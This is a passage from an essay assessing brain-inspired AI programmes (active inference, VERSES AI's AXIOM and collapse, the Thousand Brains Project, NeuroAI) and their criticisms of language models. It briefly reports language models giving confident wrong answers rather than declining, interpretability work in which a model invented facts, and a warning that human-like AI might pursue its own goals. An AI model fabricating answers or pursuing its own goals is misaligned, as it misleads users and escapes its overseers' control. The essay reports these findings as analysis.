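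Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They extended variational free energy to future observations as directly as they could, and the information term came out with the opposite sign. An agent that minimised the result would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy, so they conclude that the drive to explore is present "by construction". They still consider that drive useful, and propose another objective that keeps it, based on the difference between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants. Their argument leaves active inference as a reasonable way to design an agent, but removes much of the support for the claim that the principle requires this design.

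*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) shows how much depends on the designer. It compares active inference with a principle that Moreno-Bote helped to originate, under which an agent has no preferences and tries to make its future paths as varied as possible. The simulated agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. A source could be full or empty, and an agent had to visit it to find out which. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal provided 15, and an agent with no energy died. The active-inference agent's only preference was to avoid dying.

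The active-inference agent settled near one source and survived for a long time, while the maximum-occupancy agent kept travelling between the two. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the active-inference agent's choices more random, it roamed more but died sooner. At the setting where both agents lived about equally long, the maximum-occupancy agent switched sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active-inference agent.

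Staying near food makes sense for an agent that only needs to survive, and there was nothing to learn elsewhere in this tiny world. The researchers expect active inference to produce wider exploration in richer worlds. But a number they set by hand determined the balance between exploring and surviving.

### Can the principle be wrong?

Critics of the free-energy principle have long objected that no observation could falsify it. A supporter can say that an animal explores because it expects to gain information, or hides because it prefers safety. With suitable preferences, the mathematics can fit almost any behaviour.

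Friston accepted the point in a 2018 interview, "Of woodlice and men". He compared the free-energy principle to the principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody tries to falsify either. In his view, researchers can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it. This is a fair defence of a mathematical principle, but if the principle is compatible with every outcome, a successful experiment supports only the specific model that predicted it. Engineers also can't use the principle to determine which design for an intelligent machine will work.

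Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined some of the simplest systems to which the free energy principle should apply, and found that its mathematical assumptions held only in a narrow range of cases. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that these results were accurate but did not undermine the principle, in part because the critics had misread how surprise relates to free energy. The dispute is about how widely the principle applies. VERSES AI, a company where Friston was chief scientist, set out to answer the separate question of whether active inference makes good AI.

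### The open letter to OpenAI

On 19 December 2023 VERSES published *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* as a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. The letter began with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that reaching AGI would take "another breakthrough". OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. VERSES appealed to this clause and wrote that it was such a project.

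VERSES said it had made a breakthrough on the "tractability problem of probabilistic AI". An agent that weighs every possible state of the world soon has too many to consider. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. The company said its agents could now work in real time and in large numbers, and that they matched and often beat the best deep learning systems with orders of magnitude less data.

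The letter contained no data to support this. Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, noted the same day that the letter was short on technical detail. VERSES was more cautious in a follow-up post, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*. The company wrote that much of the work was still in progress and that "promising preliminary results" indicated the approach would match or exceed deep learning. It promised to publish the results over the following year.

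VERSES's own statements weakened its appeal to the charter. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for assistance, but VERSES said in the letter that it was still in the early stages of development. In the follow-up, it also argued that researchers should aim for a network of many specialised agents rather than AGI in the sense of one centralised system. Wright's report includes no response from OpenAI, and no public reply has come to light since.

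### Mastermind and Atari

The tests VERSES later publicised were much narrower than the claim in the letter. VERSES announced in December 2024 that Genius, its commercial software, had beaten an OpenAI model at a code-breaking game, and in February 2025 that it had beaten the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at Mastermind. These wins are weak evidence of general intelligence, because the computer scientist Donald Knuth showed in 1977 how to break any standard Mastermind code within five guesses.

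Atari games were a more serious test. A standard benchmark gives a system about two hours of play to learn each game, but VERSES set itself a limit of about 12 minutes. In January 2025 VERSES announced that its agents had matched or exceeded leading systems across multiple games with 90% less data. However, its technical post *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* gave figures for only one game, Pong, and one rival, a transformer-based agent called IRIS.

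The agent played Pong almost perfectly after 10,000 interactions in its better runs. Results varied with the random seed, though VERSES said that even the worst runs were competitive with IRIS on so little data. The company also chose which games would count, and excluded those with very rare rewards or long storylines. Four months later, its researchers published a paper on a new system, AXIOM, in which they listed Atari among the more complex problems they hoped to take on.

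### AXIOM

That paper is the best evidence VERSES produced. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that learns simple video games from the images on the screen, without a neural network. Its model has four parts:

- One part groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
- Another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next.
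- A third holds a shared collection of simple motions, such as falling or moving left.
- The last predicts which motion an object will follow, and whether the player will score, from the player's action and the nearest other object.

AXIOM starts with a small model and adds a component when no existing one explains a new observation well enough, so it can learn from a single event. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar components, and keeps a merger if expected free energy falls. For example, if the player has lost points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, AXIOM can merge these events into the rule that hitting the bottom edge anywhere loses points. To choose an action, it simulates many possible futures and scores them by expected reward and by how much information they would provide about how objects interact.

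Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they designed, called Gameworld 10k, with 10,000 steps to learn each. They compared it with two deep reinforcement learning systems, the model-free BBF and DreamerV3, which learns a world model and had already learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft. The table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs, for each system and for a version of AXIOM that ignored information gain.

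| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

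AXIOM won by a wide margin on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. The paper's text says that it equalled or beat BBF and DreamerV3 in every game, but its average was lower than both on Cross and Drive. VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’* converts the results to a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. AXIOM scored 0.77, BBF 0.49 and DreamerV3 0.48. AXIOM became competent after about 3,200 steps on average, whereas BBF needed about 16,600 and DreamerV3 about 24,200. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

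These are real gains in learning speed, but VERSES designed both AXIOM and the games used to test it. Every object in Gameworld is a single-coloured shape that moves along a continuous path and interacts with others only occasionally. AXIOM has these regularities built in as assumptions, whereas BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn them. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions by hand and that AXIOM needs a way to find its own before it can handle games like Minecraft. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, though it recovered.

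VERSES also advertised an independent check of the results, but *Verses’ AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025), the report of that check, lists one of its three preparers as a research assistant at VERSES. The public release of the code and games is a better safeguard, because anyone can rerun the tests.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to active inference. In VERSES's newsletter, Friston described AXIOM's ability to choose actions that help it learn as a key advance missing from conventional approaches. Yet AXIOM's average score was higher without the information term in eight of the ten games. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those on Cross and Drive are not. Heins and colleagues explain that the term can draw the agent towards situations that are informative but lose points. Merging components mattered far more on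 some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. AXIOM's success therefore owes more to its model of objects than to the information-seeking that distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning. Its method of updating beliefs minimises variational free energy, but machine learning researchers used that technique long before VERSES existed.

VERSES had planned to attempt ARC-AGI-3 next, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In June 2025 it reported that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, had publicly acknowledged AXIOM. The company has not published an ARC-AGI-3 score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model has since scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. In the second set-up, it used fewer actions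 than the median person on 96% of levels. The two systems are not directly comparable, because GPT-6 Astra had vast training beforehand and AXIOM had none, but AXIOM's main attraction was that it could learn a new game in few steps.

### The end of AI research at VERSES

By then VERSES was running out of money. Stockwatch's *Verses AI arranges financing, plans to save on jobs* (2025) reported that it cut staff in November 2025 while arranging new financing. Its market value was then about C$48 million. By 16 January 2026, when Stockwatch's *Verses AI slashes work force in half* (2026) reported a second round of cuts, its market value had fallen to about C$14 million. Some executives also deferred their salaries.

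In February the founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned for personal reasons, and David Scott became interim chief executive. Scott soon told VERSES's newsletter readers that the company had a product with "strong signals of market fit" and would focus on selling it. Meanwhile, Friston was using active inference to model financial markets.

On 18 June 2026 VERSES announced it would end its AI research and development. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had all failed. The president and the chief technology officer resigned after disagreements with the board over issues including unpaid wages. Friston also resigned as chief scientist, and the announcement gave no reason.

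The board's reasons do not settle whether active inference works. A company can run out of money before it turns a sound method into a product. Of the reasons given, only the state of product development bears on the technology, and slow development could reflect a flawed theory, poor software or a shortage of engineers. The company's record is stronger evidence against the claims in the 2023 letter. VERSES had two and a half years to show agents that matched deep learning at scale, but its strongest published result was on ten simple games it had designed itself.

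Friston is still a professor at University College London, which listed him as a speaker at a November symposium on minds and machines (UCL, 2026). Maxwell Ramstead, who defended the free-energy principle against Aguilera's group and later directed research at VERSES, co-founded another company, Noumenal Labs, and is an honorary research fellow at UCL. In the abstract for a September 2026 talk (University of Twente, *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture*, 2026), Ramstead called the principle potentially very useful but wrote that in some respects "it has yet to live up to the hype".

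## What the three camps say language models lack

VERSES failed to build a rival to deep learning, but its criticisms of deep learning could still be right, and the other two camps share many of them. Zador and colleagues state these criticisms most fully in their 2026 paper. They argue that current AI handles the physical world badly, stops learning when training ends, and wastes energy and data. They consider these shortcomings architectural and think scaling alone is unlikely to fix them. They also object that LLMs cannot detect gaps in their own knowledge, which they treat as part of the learning problem, although it can be tested separately.

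### Words without experience

A child has already spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy." Zador and colleagues write that an LLM knows the word only from the words that appear around it in text. In the longer report by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Joe Paton asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything.

Supporters of active inference explain why acting should matter. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues contrast living things with "passive" generative AI. An animal has to use its model to predict and control what it will sense when it acts, so every action tests the model. Someone who only watches a street sees umbrellas and wet pavements together, but someone who opens an umbrella on a dry day learns that umbrellas don't bring rain. Pezzulo and colleagues consider such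 tests essential to genuine understanding. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that even perception is active, because almost every sensation follows an action, such as an eye movement.

Viviane Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, gave a more technical reason on The Jim Rutt Show. Deep learning works best when developers can shuffle a huge set of examples and show them to the network many times. An animal can't shuffle its experiences, because what it learns affects what it does, and therefore what it experiences next.

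Qihui Xu and colleagues tested something close to the "heavy" argument in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared how people and LLMs of GPT-4's generation rated about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed well on qualities such as emotional tone, less well on what the senses perceive, and least on how the body is involved. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities. Text therefore conveys much of what words mean but loses some of what people learn through their bodies, and other kinds of data can restore part of it.

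"Passive" also describes today's models less well than those of 2024, because developers now also train LLMs with reinforcement learning. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries a fix is testing a prediction by acting, though only on software. Zador and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is a partial exception, but note that systems trained this way usually act in simulators or games.

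### Robots and driverless cars

Robots provide a harder test. Many now use vision-language-action models. To build one, developers take a network trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. In Google DeepMind's RT-2, released in 2023, training on web data helped the robot deal with objects and instructions that were missing from the robot recordings, but it added no new movements.

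In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The model had trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly a hundred places, along with data from other robots and the web. Later that year a successor, π*0.6, learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections, and more than doubled its rate of work on some of the hardest tasks.

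These results support the view that physical skill requires experience of acting. But the robots' experience was used to train transformers, so the results are no evidence that a brain-like design is necessary. Fellous and colleagues reply that vision-language-action models are "not a silver bullet" for robotics. The models work in separate turns, while a robot has to control its body continuously, and the models aren't reliable enough for physical work. As late as October 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that no machine could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, including cracking the egg and separating the yolk.

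The body is part of the problem. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and tendons store and release energy in ways that make movement easier to control. Zador and colleagues want engineers to design a robot's body and controller together, just as animals' bodies and brains evolved together. The proposal is sensible, but it is more a criticism of robots than of language models.

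In a discussion with Clay, Rutt imagined giving an AI only what a 17-year-old has seen of driving, plus two weeks of practice, and asking it to drive safely. Clay agreed that deep networks were not the solution. Waymo's driverless taxis rely on deep networks, laser sensors and detailed maps, and learn from far more driving than any teenager. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026). A machine can evidently drive well without learning as a teenager does, but this doesn't refute Clay's point about learning from small amounts of data.

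California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. A learner driver would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing, so the incident fits Zador and colleagues' complaint that AI is brittle in unusual situations. Such situations are rare, so Waymo's cars can be much safer than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would.

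### Learning that stops

The brain learns at several speeds. Zador and colleagues adopt an influential account in which the hippocampus stores an event after one or a few exposures, while the cortex slowly learns what many events have in common. The hippocampus replays recent events during sleep, so the cortex can absorb them gradually without losing older knowledge.

In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), Subutai Ahmad of Numenta described a study of adult mice in which about 30% of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared every four days and new ones replaced them. Most of these were weak, while strong synapses tended to stay. Ahmad's theory is that the brain constantly makes tentative connections and keeps the useful ones.

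An LLM, by contrast, changes its weights (the strengths of its connections) during training but not during use. Developers have three main ways to make up for this, and Zador and colleagues find fault with each:

- Retrieval searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, but the model's own knowledge stays the same.
- A long context lets a model take in millions of word fragments at once, where earlier models managed thousands, but it is empty again in the next session.
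- Fine-tuning does change the weights, but developers usually do it offline, and it can damage what the model already knew.

Zador and colleagues describe these as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". That fairly describes the first two, but simulated memory may be good enough for many purposes. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. Written notes can evidently substitute for much of the learning needed during a game. They are less likely to replace what a physician learns from thousands of patients, since much of that is hard to put into words.

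Researchers are also trying to let models update themselves. In "Self-Adapting Language Models" (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write study material about a new passage and then train on that material. The model could then answer 47% of questions about the passage from memory, up from 33%. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Monty avoids this problem by storing each object separately, which is much harder to do with knowledge as interconnected as a language model's. Later in 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that networks forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement than when they copy examples, so reinforcement reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

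This objection has held up better than the camps' others, though machines have one compensating advantage. Zador and colleagues complain that a self-driving car learns from an unusual junction only when its maker pools the fleet's data and sends out new software. But every car in the fleet then learns the lesson, whereas human drivers have to learn it one by one.

### Knowing what they do not know

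Zador and colleagues argue that an LLM has no knowledge of its own limits, whereas people who have never done any plumbing know that they can't do it. If the LLM's training data on a topic are thin or contradictory, it produces a fluent falsehood with "no internal signal that anything is wrong". They attribute this to the lack of both a record of what the model has and has not experienced and a grounded world model against which to check its answers.

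The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that can't answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

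If the cause were something that all LLMs lack, their rates should be similar. The nearly fifteenfold difference suggests that much depends on how developers train and configure them. A model that declined every question would score zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model knows its limits. But a 2025 comparison by OpenAI also gave the share of correct answers. o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The two models knew about the same amount, but o4-mini guessed far more often. In the accompanying paper, "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Adam Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

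There is also direct evidence that a language model can have an internal signal of whether it knows something. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of internal features made the model decline questions by default, and features that responded to familiar names switched that group off. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, the model invented facts about a person it did not know. The signal can therefore be wrong, for instance when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Zador and colleagues are right that LLMs often fail to recognise their own ignorance, but the evidence does not support their claim that the architecture prevents LLMs from recognising it.

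### Fifty gigawatt-hours and twenty watts

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so one training run takes as much energy as about 14,000 brains use over that period.

But in the same paper, Zador and colleagues describe the structure of a newborn's brain as the result of "uncountable" training trials over evolutionary history. If those trials count, the comparison reverses. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Even if they lived only twenty years on average, their brains would have used as much energy as 8 million training runs, without counting their animal ancestors.

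Comparing an LLM's training with a human lifetime is too harsh, and comparing it with evolution is too generous, because training has to do much of evolution's work as well as a lifetime's. Zador pointed out in a 2019 paper that the genome, with about 3 billion letters, is far too small to specify all of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Evolution therefore supplies a plan for a brain that learns quickly, but very little of what an adult knows.

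In practice, it matters more that developers can copy a trained model, whereas every child has to start again. The energy for training is then spread over all the model's users, and the energy needed to run it becomes important. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds, but an agent that works for hours uses far more.

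Zador and colleagues are more persuasive about what causes the waste. Ordinary chips keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, and only a small fraction of its neurons fire at any moment. They also object that transformers use billions of parameters at every step regardless of the input, but many LLMs now use only some of their parameters at each step. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion for each word fragment. More efficient chips would make AI cheaper and more widely available, but high energy use doesn't show that LLMs can't become general.

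The complaint that LLMs need too much data has a similar weakness. Zador and colleagues write that a child recognises dogs after a handful of examples, while an LLM needs practically the whole internet, but the child has already spent years looking at the world. LeCun often argues that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have read. A network trained on many images can also learn a new category from a few examples. The difference is clearer for language, since a child learns to talk from millions of words and an LLM from trillions.

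### Mathematics before omelettes

The 2023 manifesto argued that the hard part of general AI would be matching animals' perception and movement, and that human-level thought would be a much smaller step from there. AI has advanced in the opposite order. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, while household robots still struggled with kitchen tasks.

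Moravec claimed that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Zador and colleagues cite this claim, and the contrast between mathematics and housework supports it. Moravec also claimed that abstract thought depends on older sensorimotor knowledge. This may be true of people, but the proof shows that a machine can do advanced mathematics without first acquiring an animal's physical skills.

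*Active inference goes to school* offers a way to defend a weaker version of the second claim. It concedes that nobody can rule out that a system without a body understands, but argues that an LLM's understanding would still rest on human experience, because people with bodies wrote the text it learns from. That may well be true, and it explains why text is such a rich source. It also means that a machine can get the benefits of a body without having one, so engineers don't have to repeat the evolutionary sequence.

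Zador and colleagues also point out that the brain's language network is separate from the systems for other kinds of thought, and conclude that language-centred AI explores only a narrow part of what intelligence can be. But developers have obtained strong mathematical reasoning from models first trained on language, so this separation in the brain does not seem to limit machines.

This evidence doesn't suggest that text alone can give a machine physical skill. Training on web data gave RT-2 no new movements, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't help a robot crack an egg. If general intelligence includes every task a person can do, a general AI will need to learn from physical action, or from recordings or simulations of it. But the proof counts against treating that kind of learning as the foundation for all other abilities.

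### How far each camp goes

The camps draw different conclusions from these objections. VERSES was the most combative, declaring in an open letter that "deep learning is not enough" and that deep learning was unlikely to lead to safe, adaptable AGI because it lacked generalisability, explainability and governability. A system could lack the last two, meaning that people could not understand or control it, and still be very capable. Even VERSES called its approach complementary to LLMs.

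The Thousand Brains Project is polite about deep learning but disagrees with it more deeply. Clay and colleagues describe their work as an "alternative, complementary form of AI" and would leave protein structure prediction to deep learning. In an interview quoted in *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, a thread on the project's forum, Hawkins says he is not against ChatGPT and that Numenta has made language models cheaper to run. But Clay and colleagues want their system to do anything the neocortex can do, including language. They also reject starting with a model trained on internet data and adding physical skills later, which is how developers build vision-language-action models. If those models keep improving, that will be evidence against the project's central assumption.

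Zador and colleagues are the most cautious, since they present NeuroAI as preparation for a time when current methods stop improving.

The term AGI may cause some of the disagreement. In Fellous and colleagues' report, Christopher Kanan argues for replacing it with separate terms for economic automation and human-like cognition. He expects LLMs to lead to something like the ship's computer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which knows more than any person and acts through software but has no goals of its own. Human-like AI would have to learn continually, simulate outcomes internally instead of "talking to think", and have some form of body. Kanan warns that too few people might control the ship's computer, and that human-like AI might pursue its own goals.

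This distinction shows how LLMs can transform mathematics and still lack abilities that every animal has. But Kanan's definition of human-like AI requires continual learning and a body, so today's LLMs don't qualify whatever else they achieve. Kanan also limits the ship's computer to "mixing old ideas in new ways", which is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unless human mathematicians mostly do the same. The two kinds of AI are also less distinct than Kanan suggests. Nursing, plumbing and cooking are economically valuable, so even the economic version of AGI may need physical skills that text can't provide.
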